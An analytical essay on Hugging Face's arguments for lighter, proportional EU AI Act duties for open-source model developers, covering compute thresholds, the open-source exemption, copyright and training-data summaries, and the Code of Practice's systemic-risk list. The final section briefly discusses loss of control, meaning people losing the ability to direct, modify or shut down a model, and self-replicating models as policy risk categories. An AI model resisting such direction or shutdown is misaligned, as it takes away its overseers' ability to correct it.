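# Hugging Face's case for proportional duties on open-source developers under the EU AI Act

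## The EU rules for general-purpose models and what Hugging Face asked for

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's main law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose models, the large models that can write, translate or program and that other companies build into their products. The Act calls anyone who develops such a model and places it on the EU market a "provider". Since 2 August 2025, providers have had documentation and copyright duties, and providers of the most capable models have also had safety duties. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties.

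Some providers keep their models private and sell access to them. Others publish the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, change and share the model. Hugging Face, a US company that runs the largest platform for sharing open models, commented on each draft of the Code. It argued that the duties suited large companies and would shut out small, non-commercial and open developers.

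### Two tiers, measured in computing

The Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. The practical test for both is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission treats these criteria only as an indication. A model above the threshold doesn't count if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller model can count if it is general enough.

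The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The provider may argue in the notification that the model lacks such capabilities, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also assign a model to this tier if it is below the threshold.

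Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute. The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A model with one billion parameters reaches the lower threshold of 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, which fits the Commission's remark that this threshold corresponds to a model of that size and a large dataset. On 15 trillion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10^23 operations and one with 70 billion needs about 6 × 10^24, both below the upper threshold. A model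 with 400 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

The lower threshold also covers some models built outside companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) lists BLOOM among the models that might count as general-purpose. BLOOM, a multilingual model that an open research collaboration produced in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 366 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 4 × 10^23.

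### Duties and the open-source exemption

Articles 53, 54 and 55 contain the main duties. The table compares how they apply to a closed model below the systemic-risk threshold, an open model below it, and an open model above it.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
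| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy to comply with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities (Art. 53(3)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere (Art. 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
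| Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity (Art. 55) | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is therefore partial, and it does not cover models with systemic risk. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, an August 2025 guide by staff at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation, could not identify any model that belonged in the last column.

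A provider must meet three conditions to use the exemption:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The weights are public, along with information on the model's architecture and use.
- The provider does not charge for the model or make money from it in some other way.

Paragraph 2 of the official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, sets out the licence and publication conditions. The bar on monetisation comes instead from Recital 103, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, and the Commission's guidelines explain what it covers. Neither recitals nor guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act based on its guidelines, so a small developer would be unwise to count on a different reading.

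Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids commercial use or carries an acceptable-use policy. The guidelines make an exception for specific and proportionate restrictions that address a serious risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify. Hugging Face accordingly puts OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, under the reduced duties and Meta's Llama 3-8B under the full ones, although anyone can download either. BLOOM is a harder case because its licence forbids a list of uses, and its developers would have to show that the exception covers those restrictions.

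The Commission also defines monetisation broadly. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for access, makes users buy support or training, shows them advertisements on its own platform, or requires their personal data for access. Uploading a model to an open repository is not monetisation in itself.

### Who counts as a provider

A developer who is not a provider has none of these duties. Non-commercial work might fall outside the Act altogether in two ways, but developers cannot safely rely on either.

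One open question is what counts as "commercial". A developer places a model on the market by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include offering it as a free download. When Hugging Face published its guide, no authority had yet decided what this phrase means for AI models. The closest guidance is in the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product rules. Under it, each case depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supply by charities and hobbyists is normally not commercial, but supply by a non-profit that operates in a business context can be. Hugging Face also cites the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected products, under which supplying open-source software that its makers do not monetise is not a commercial activity. It concedes that this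 probably does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act.

Wernick and Meding read "commercial" more widely, to cover anything done in a professional context. They point out that the definition of a provider includes public authorities. On either reading, the Blue Guide's reference to regularity is awkward for serious non-profits, which look less like hobbyists the better they do their work. EleutherAI, for example, began as a group of volunteers and had released more than two dozen language models by mid-2023.

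Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" from the Act. Hugging Face tells developers that they are exempt when the work is "primarily aimed" at releasing a scientific artifact, which is looser than the article's "sole purpose". Wernick and Meding also question whether the exclusion covers public releases. It mentions putting a model into service, which means first use by the developer or a direct partner, but uploading weights to a public repository looks more like placing them on the market. Another recital exempts people who develop general-purpose models for science, but, like the one on monetisation, it is not binding.

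The strongest argument against applying the Act to academics who publish models is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science, so the Act's silence on publishing models should not be read as covering academic publication. Those who think the Act does apply answer that legislators protected science through explicit exceptions, which do not include publication. That seems right as a reading of the text, though a court might well disagree if a case involving a university ever reached it.

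They advise researchers to label a model as for research only and restrict access accordingly, but admit that this fits general-purpose models poorly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model released under a research-only licence loses the open-source exemption. A laboratory that follows the advice but turns out not to qualify for the research exclusion would therefore face the same duties as a closed company.

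The rules are much clearer for people who adapt someone else's model. In December 2024, Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), by Bruna Trevelin, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Yacine Jernite, warned that fine-tuned models would also have to comply. The July 2025 guidelines largely removed this concern. Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold is one third of 10^23 floating-point operations, or one third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model. Those who exceed the threshold have to document only the modification.

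Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so under the rule of thumb only the number of tokens matters. A developer who starts from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. Few developers who adapt open models come near that, so the burden of the Act falls on those who train models from scratch.

### How the Code was made and what it does

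The Act leaves much of the detail to the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the Code. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all providers, and the other three dealt with systemic risk. Companies, academics, civil society groups and member states commented through a plenary and the working groups.

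Model providers also had their own workshops. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they contributed at one on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed "provider workshops" among the places where they would gather feedback on the next version. The chairs had a reason to consult providers, since the Code is of little use if the companies it addresses refuse to sign, but the workshops gave those companies access to the chairs that most other participants lacked. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face complained that the list of systemic risks followed the largest developers' own safety frameworks, presumably because those firms would agree to it more readily.

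The final code of practice of 10 July 2025 is voluntary, but Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that relies on neither must show the Commission that its own method is adequate. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain and took part in the copyright discussions, notes that the code's legal effect depended on approval by the AI Office and the board of member states. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories can also expect fewer audits and simpler requests for information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply with the Act. A five-person team, unlike a company with a legal department, probably cannot design and defend its own method, so for such a team the voluntary code is close to mandatory.

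### Hugging Face's interest and its submissions

In a submission to the US government, Hugging Face (2025) described its platform as the most widely used for sharing and collaborating on machine-learning systems. By mid-2023 it already hosted more than 250,000 models. The company depends on people continuing to upload models, so a rule that makes a university group hesitate to publish weights directly hurts its business. Its claims about burdens therefore need checking, as a large laboratory's would. But running the platform also lets the company see more small projects closely than almost anyone else in the debate.

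Its position predates the Code. On 26 July 2023 it published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, LAION and Open Future. The occasion, as Open Future (2023) explained, was the European Parliament's version of the Act, which contained new rules for "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models. The coalition made five requests:

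- define the "components" of AI that the law mentions;
- make clear that building open components together and posting them in public repositories triggers no duties;
- have the planned AI Office work with open-source developers;
- allow limited testing in real conditions under the research exception;
- set proportional requirements for foundation models.

The coalition based its last request on specific objections to Parliament's text. Parliament wanted developers to have a quality management system, which requires a definite product and staff who know the law. It wanted them to measure energy use, but volunteer projects often train on computers that someone else runs. It wanted them to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years without being a legal entity. The coalition proposed baseline duties for every foundation model in service or on the market, with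 heavier duties for models in commercial deployment or above a threshold. The final Act has a similar two-tier structure, but it is more lenient on technical documentation, which the coalition had accepted as a baseline duty.

Hugging Face's public list of its policy papers shows how closely it followed the process from there.

| Step in Brussels | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|
| AI Office consultation on general-purpose models, 2024 | Survey answers and a free-text submission, September 2024 |
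| First draft of the Code, 14 November 2024 | Comments in November; public summary on 12 December |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Comments to working groups 1 and 2, January 2025 |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Public comments, 13 March |
| Consultation on the Commission's guidelines, from 22 April 2025 | Response, May 2025 |

### The argument for proportional duties

In the company's published summaries of these submissions and in the coalition paper, the core argument runs as follows.

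1. Open development is valuable to people other than the developers. It lowers the cost of entry, and it lets outsiders study how models work and where they fail.
2. Open developers tend to have little money and few lawyers. They also share control of a project with others and cannot foresee every use of what they release.
3. Some duties in the Code assume a company that controls the whole chain. Hugging Face's examples are a copyright policy that each developer must write for itself, and assessments of risks for which no accepted scientific method exists.
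4. Large companies can absorb such duties, or produce documents that look like compliance. Small developers depend on shared public methods, and where there are none they have no way to comply.
5. The strictest tier will not remain a club of large firms. The drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, but small teams are reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on open work.
6. The duties will therefore concentrate the technology in a few companies and weaken independent research on its risks. The remedy is common standards, lighter procedures for small developers, and more public information.

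Much of the argument depends on the fifth step. If only rich companies ever train models with more than 10^25 operations, the safety duties do not exclude any small developers, whatever other faults those duties have, and the complaint applies only to the copyright and documentation duties.

"Proportional" covers two demands here. One is that duties grow with the harm a model could do, whoever made it. The other is that duties be lighter for providers that are small, have few resources or are non-commercial. The coalition wanted both in 2023. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face objected that the text mostly tied proportionality to "the risk, not the developer type". The final Code contains some of both, including simplified procedures for small and medium-sized companies. The two demands conflict when a small team releases a very capable model, because the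 team's size would justify lighter duties but the possible harm would not.

Hugging Face wanted fewer requirements in some areas, but it asked for more disclosure than the drafters offered. It welcomed an exemption from the documentation format for open models without systemic risk, and it wanted three of the four risks on the third draft's mandatory list removed. It supported the transparency duties in the first draft and wanted more of the information to reach the public as well as the AI Office. When the third draft cut those duties back, Hugging Face called them "severely diminished". It objected that only the authorities would now see data on energy use, the handling of personal data and certain evaluations, and it regretted that the draft discouraged companies from sharing evaluation results.

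This request also suits the company's users. According to its December 2024 guide, many open developers already document their models and track their data sources. Wider disclosure would therefore add little work for them, and it would require closed competitors to publish information they now keep private.

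## Copyright and documentation duties for a small open developer

The provider of an open model below the systemic-risk tier has two substantial duties: to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training data. Both come from Article 53 of the Act, so the Code could simplify them but not remove them. Hugging Face's objection to having a copyright policy at all was therefore an objection to the Act. Its other objections concerned the work that the Code would add, and the amount of that work changed considerably between drafts.

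### Four versions of the copyright policy

EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Rightsholders often opt out through robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should not visit. In its copyright policy, a provider mainly has to explain how it finds and respects these opt-outs.

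Under the first draft, each provider would have had to write and implement its own copyright policy. Hugging Face replied that this would lead to inconsistent practices. It argued that small and collaborative teams could not bear the cost the way integrated companies could, and that they had to allow for many more uses of their work. Rightsholders would also suffer, because they would have to deal with a different crawler and complaints procedure for every developer. Hugging Face proposed common guidance on what makes a policy acceptable at each stage of development, presumably so that someone who publishes a dataset would not need the same policy as someone who trains a model.

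The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, attached 16 performance indicators to its copyright measures and exempted SMEs from seven of them, as well as from the duty to let rightsholders lodge complaints. Most of these exemptions removed only paperwork. A small firm still had to keep its crawler away from piracy sites, for example, but it didn't have to document which ones. The draft was also demanding for anyone who trained on public datasets. A provider without sufficient assurances about a dataset had to make reasonable efforts to judge from random samples whether the data was collected lawfully.

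The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) removed the indicators and the SME exemptions that went with them. It kept only an introductory statement that compliance should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacities. It also reduced the dataset check to reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler had obeyed robots.txt. Hugging Face welcomed the plan to settle at EU level which other opt-out methods count, because small developers benefit from rules they can follow without lawyers. But it complained that SMEs could no longer tell when they were exempt, and that a policy on EU copyright law was especially hard for organisations whose releases serve open-ended uses in many jurisdictions.

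The final version of the chapter includes a reminder that copyright law still applies to material scraped by others, but no dataset check. Its relief for SMEs is even narrower than the third draft's, because the introductory statement now covers only commitments "that require proportionate measures", and the word "proportionate" appears in just one commitment, on safeguards against infringing outputs. All signatories, whatever their size, must handle complaints.

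Signatories must also check their policy against a member state's copyright law before they copy works there. The check depends on where the provider copies works, not on where people use the model, so a team that collects data and trains in one country has only that country's law to check. The requirement is therefore less of a setback for Hugging Face's position on jurisdictions than it may seem.

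### The dispute over acceptable-use policies

The second draft also required providers to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of their models, in an acceptable-use policy or similar terms. A separate list set out what such a policy should contain, including criteria for closing users' accounts. Such criteria make sense for a hosted service but not for a model file that anyone can download.

The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* describes how the Code's rules on restricting model use changed between drafts. The organisation maintains the standard definition of open-source software, which forbids licences from discriminating against fields of use. It told the drafters that open developers would have to choose between following the Code and being open source, and that users could remove or ignore the restrictions. When the second draft brought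 no improvement, it wrote to the chairs with like-minded organisations. The third draft made acceptable-use policies optional and exempted models under open licences from the duty to prohibit infringing uses.

The second draft already exempted ordinary open models from the documentation measures that called for a full acceptable-use policy, so the main obstacle for them was the prohibition. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a licence with an acceptable-use policy generally does not qualify for the open-source exemption, so a developer who obeyed the Code might have lost the exemption. Under the final chapter, open-source providers need only tell users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, which should take a sentence or two.

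Closed developers also benefited. The Open Source Initiative's representative confirmed on its forum that the policies had become optional for every general-purpose model, although the organisation would have been satisfied with an exemption for open models alone.

### A lighter form and less disclosure

Hugging Face had argued that some of the Code's documentation requirements were redundant for open models, and it considered the matter settled when the third draft exempted those models from the documentation form. The exemption was hardly a concession, since the second draft had already included it, as Article 53(2) of the Act requires.

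Hugging Face's demand for wider disclosure mattered more for other developers' models than for its own. It objected that the third draft no longer gave downstream developers information on the composition of the training data, which they could have used to check whether a model's training data included the test questions, since this inflates its scores. It also argued that developers who want to document their data may hold back if the documentation exposes them to legal scrutiny that more secretive competitors avoid.

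Hugging Face complained that the third draft newly limited energy, personal-data and evaluation information to authorities. This was mistaken, since the second draft's documentation table already reserved all three for them. The drafters also did not adopt Hugging Face's position on whether the public should have this information. According to Hugging Face's guide to the final rules, providers must publish contact details for requests, give the relevant documentation to authorities and downstream developers who ask, and keep it for ten years. The 2023 coalition had objected to a ten-year rule on behalf of volunteer projects, but the final one exempts open models below the systemic-risk tier.

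### SmolLM3 as a worked example

SmolLM3 is a small language model that Hugging Face released on 8 July 2025. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), it has 3 billion parameters and its main training run used 11.2 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11.2 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

Later training on long texts, reasoning and instructions adds about 2 percent to the training compute. The hardware figures are consistent with the compute estimate. Hugging Face used 384 Nvidia H100 chips for 24 days, which implies about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, roughly a quarter of the chip's theoretical peak. SmolLM3 is therefore at about one-fiftieth of the upper threshold but twice the lower one, so even a model this small normally counts as general-purpose.

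Its Apache 2.0 licence should qualify it for the open-source exemption. Hugging Face then owes no technical documentation to authorities or downstream developers, and no EU representative although it is a US company. If it follows the Code, it still needs:

- a written copyright policy, with someone responsible for it;
- technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training texts;
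- a notice to users about infringing uses;
- a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders;
- a public summary of the training data.

The Code's rules on crawling require almost nothing of Hugging Face, which reports in its training-data summary that it ran no crawler. It also reports using no licensed, private or user data. The company names eight large public datasets, links to a full list for pre-training, and discloses that it generated extra data with two open-weight Qwen models.

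The safeguards against infringing outputs are harder. Once the weights are public, the provider cannot filter what the model produces on other people's computers, so it has to act before release, for example by removing duplicate texts so that the model memorises less. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that measures on outputs go beyond the Act, because Article 53(1)(c) concerns the copying of works for training. It also pointed out that an output can lawfully resemble a protected work, as a parody or quotation does. If COMMUNIA is right, these safeguards, the most difficult item on the list, come from the Code rather than the Act.

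Hugging Face apparently produced the data summary for SmolLM3 quickly. Because the model came out before 2 August 2025, the company had until August 2027 to publish one. But the AI Accountability Lab's *SmolLM3-3B* dates the summary's last update to 25 July 2025, one day after the Commission released the template.

### What the final Code gave Hugging Face

| Request | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
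| Common guidance on copyright policies for each stage of development | One set of measures for all signatories, but each writes its own policy and no guidance distinguishes the stages | Partly met |
| Shared standards for opt-outs | Robots.txt, plus other protocols that standards bodies adopt or that stakeholders agree on in EU-level talks | Met |
| Rules that suit open datasets | No duty to check datasets collected by others | Met |
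| Clear exemptions for SMEs | An introductory statement that reaches one commitment | Refused |
| An easier policy for releases across jurisdictions | A check of national law wherever the provider copies works | Refused |
| No redundant documentation for open models | Exempt, as the Act requires | Met |
| A clear link between the Code's duties and the data summary | The copyright chapter calls the two duties complementary | Partly met |
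| More information for the public | Public data summary; other documentation on request to authorities and downstream developers | Mostly refused |

Hugging Face was most successful when it asked for a common method and least successful when it asked for an exemption based on size. For a small project that trains on datasets collected by others, as SmolLM3 does, the missing dataset check probably matters more than the lost SME exemptions, which mostly removed paperwork.

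### Whether small teams can comply

The data summary allows a direct test of the claim that small developers cannot cope with their duties. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the Commission's template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. One evaluator marked each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another verified the marks. The researchers weighted the checks by importance and calculated separate grades for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

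In January 2026 they found four labelled summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish volunteer project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list kept by the Dublin research group behind the study, covered 80 summaries. These are some of the grades:

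| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France, Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

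*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) concluded that small teams can meet the duty "without being overburdened". The grades don't quite establish that, because they measure the quality of documents, not the hours spent on them, and a team that gave up on releasing a model would not appear in the list. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped for a small-model developer, since it employs policy staff. Gahntz also co-wrote Hugging Face's guide to the Act. SpeakLeash is closer to the kind of developer Hugging Face had in mind, and its main fault was referring readers to outside papers for details of its datasets.

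Even so, the results suggest that this duty does not shut small developers out. The template requires the most detail about public datasets, which open projects tend to rely on, and much less about licensed or private data. Open projects can usually meet that requirement by linking to existing pages.

Copyright policies cannot be tested in the same way, because the Code only encourages providers to publish a summary of theirs. They also have no official template. Experience with data summaries suggests that a standard form would help small teams considerably, which supports Hugging Face's original proposal for common guidance more than it supports an exemption.

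### Rightsholders and "open-washing"

The strongest argument against lighter copyright duties for small developers is that a novelist whose book ends up in a training set has the same interest in it regardless of the developer's size. Major rightsholders already thought the third draft too weak, saying in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that it "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights against crawlers.

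Hugging Face argues that shared opt-out standards help both authors and developers, since an author could opt out once instead of approaching every developer. That is a good argument for common standards, but it does not justify the second draft's exemption of SMEs from handling complaints, because an author who has opted out still needs someone to write to when the opt-out fails.

For SmolLM3, Hugging Face relied on the organisations that maintain the datasets it used to handle opt-outs, and took the latest version of each dataset so that recent opt-outs would carry over. It reports that all the crawled data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that follows robots.txt. But the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites reporting by *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. The Code does not require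 a dataset check, which spares small teams a lot of work but also means that it does not oblige anyone who trains on such an archive to look into reports like this.

Hugging Face and civil society groups mostly agreed on transparency. COMMUNIA asked for public lists of each provider's crawlers, the piracy sites it excludes and the opt-out methods it recognises. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the data-summary template for accepting broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets instead of the precise figures the group had proposed.

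Critics of the open-source exemption worry about "open-washing", in which a company benefits from openness while disclosing little. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, notes that the Act's definition requires neither access to the training data nor enough information to reproduce the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude restrictive licences such as Meta's, but a company can still publish weights under a permissive licence and reveal almost nothing about the data. The grades for Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V4, both open-weight models, show that the problem is real, although Microsoft did not label the Phi-4 document as its official summary. The AI Accountability Lab found no summary at all for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight release.

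Hugging Face's position holds up fairly well against this objection, because the company sought relief from the documentation form and not from the data summary, the only duty that requires open developers to disclose their data. The Commission has begun to enforce that duty. In August 2026 it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies had not published a data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

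## The list of systemic risks that developers must assess

The copyright and documentation duties apply to models as small as SmolLM3, but the Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Every provider of such a model must assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Hugging Face objected to this list mostly on scientific grounds. It called the list its main concern with the first draft and still considered it a fundamental problem in the third.

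### Why Hugging Face expected the list to exclude small developers

In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face argued that a developer can prove due diligence on a risk only with a method that rests on scientific consensus. Cyber offence comes close to having such a method, because researchers can describe specific attacks and measure whether a model helps with them, but the other three risks on the list have none. Large companies could still publish results "somewhat thematically related" to those risks, but small and open developers could not, so the duty would keep them from building the most capable models.

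Hugging Face's objection was not based on cost alone. It expected cyber-offence tests to be expensive for small developers at first, but thought collaboration would make them affordable. The table compares its view of each risk with the definition in the final Code.

| Risk | Hugging Face in March 2025 | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The most concrete of the four, with harms that developers can measure and reduce | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
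| CBRN weapons | Not an immediate risk, according to a study it quoted | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain |
| Harmful manipulation | No convincing evidence that better models play a major role in misinformation, and developers could define both words as they liked | Enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do |
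| Loss of control | Closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |

The first draft of the Code listed six categories of systemic risk. In December 2024, Hugging Face argued that two of them, cyber offence and large-scale discrimination, were better grounded than the rest, and that a third, the use of AI to automate research, was at most a factor in other risks. By the third draft, the drafters had removed automated research from the mandatory list, and the final Code treats it as a possible source of risk, in line with Hugging Face's view. But they had also removed discrimination, while keeping the three categories that Hugging Face considered less well grounded.

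### The alternative list

Hugging Face thought the main danger was unintentional harm from companies building immature models into services that millions of people depend on, and that the drafters had focused on the wrong risks. It proposed three categories of risk, each with its own research programme.

- **Failures in critical deployments.** Faulty AI-written code could cause an outage like the one that followed CrowdStrike's failed security update in 2024, or errors in several public services could fall on the same group of people. Research would cover formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and the way biases add up across services.
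- **Information security at scale.** Models that absorb large amounts of personal data could expose it to military intelligence or to misuse like the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Research would develop ways to keep such data out of training sets and test how much models can infer about individuals.
- **Abuse at scale.** Hackers could use a model to search terabytes of data for leaked passwords and weaknesses. Research would measure a model's performance on legitimate and hostile tasks together, to show the trade-off between them.

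The last category overlaps with cyber offence, but the first two would have changed what providers spend their time on. Hugging Face also wanted people outside the companies, such as the AI Office's scientific panel, to direct the research, while developers supplied information about their models and applied the findings. This would avoid duplicate work and conflicts of interest, and a small team could use the results without having its own safety department.

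As a fallback, Hugging Face asked the drafters to move the three disputed risks to the third draft's list of "other types", at least until a review in two years. Large developers worried about these risks could continue their research voluntarily.

### What the final Code requires

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) kept all four risks on the mandatory list, so Hugging Face got neither its main request nor its fallback. It did gain something on breadth, because providers must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes major accidents, disruption of critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring providers to assess the four risks in every case and search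 for others.

Some of the Act's negotiators had pressed for providers to assess more risks. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible for technology, complained that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". Hugging Face agreed with them that the mandatory list was too narrow, but wanted three of the risks already on it to become optional.

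The Code requires less of developers' methods than Hugging Face assumes in its argument. Providers must use techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art", and according to the chapter, the best ways to establish a model's safety are still developing. A developer therefore needs to use the best available method, even if scientists have not agreed on it. This answers the claim that nobody could comply, but it does little to prevent empty paperwork, because each provider writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

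Staffing is a more practical problem for small teams. The people who evaluate a model need expertise in the particular risk, and the Code gives a PhD or three years of relevant work as examples. Few five-person teams include a virologist, a security researcher and a specialist in persuasion. Evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days for an evaluation, plus enough computing power and engineering support. Independent outsiders must usually evaluate the model as well.

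The Code offers some relief:

- SMEs may be exempt from some reporting.
- SMEs can ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, although the office does not have to provide it.
- A provider of any size can go without external evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.
- A provider can skip the external evaluation of a risk if its model is no more dangerous in that respect than a "safe reference model", such as one that has already passed the full assessment.

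The reference-model rule could help open developers in particular. A provider that uses someone else's model as a reference needs detailed knowledge of it, including its parameters. A well-documented open model can meet that condition, but a competitor's closed model normally cannot. Using open models this way is close to the shared science that Hugging Face asked for. But the new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant tests, beyond negligible or harmless differences, so the rule does little for a small team that advances the state of the art.

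### What the Act itself names

Hugging Face based its case on the Act as well as on science. It cited Recital 110, which explains systemic risk and gives examples such as major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and effects on democratic processes and information. These examples fit Hugging Face's own categories well.

The full text, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, also covers most of what Hugging Face wanted to remove. It lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention, among them:

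- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent";
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights.

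Three of the four risks on the Code's list appear almost by name in the recital. Manipulation is a looser match, since the recital refers to disinformation, not persuasion in general. The drafters were therefore following the Act as well as the large developers' safety frameworks, which Hugging Face had suspected were their only source. The recital does support Hugging Face on one point, because alongside weapons and cyberattacks it includes discrimination and privacy, which the Code's mandatory list omits.

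The Act's definition of systemic risk also poses a problem for the alternative list. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hugging Face used the phrase for systems that companies market as capable of important work, such as writing secure code or deciding on benefits. But a mediocre model can also write faulty code that brings down a hospital network. If the harm comes from careless deployment, it is hard to call it specific to the most advanced models. Hugging Face could reply that nobody would give critical work to a weak model. That seems partly right, though companies have often trusted unreliable software.

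The definition also covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. It does not require scientists to have agreed on how to measure them.

### Whether poor measurement is a reason to wait

Hugging Face argues in its comments that researchers cannot yet measure three of the risks well, and that developers should therefore not have to assess them for now. The drafters accepted the first claim but rejected the second. In the Code, they invoke the precautionary principle for risks with too little data for a complete assessment, and tell providers to take account of where research and adoption are heading.

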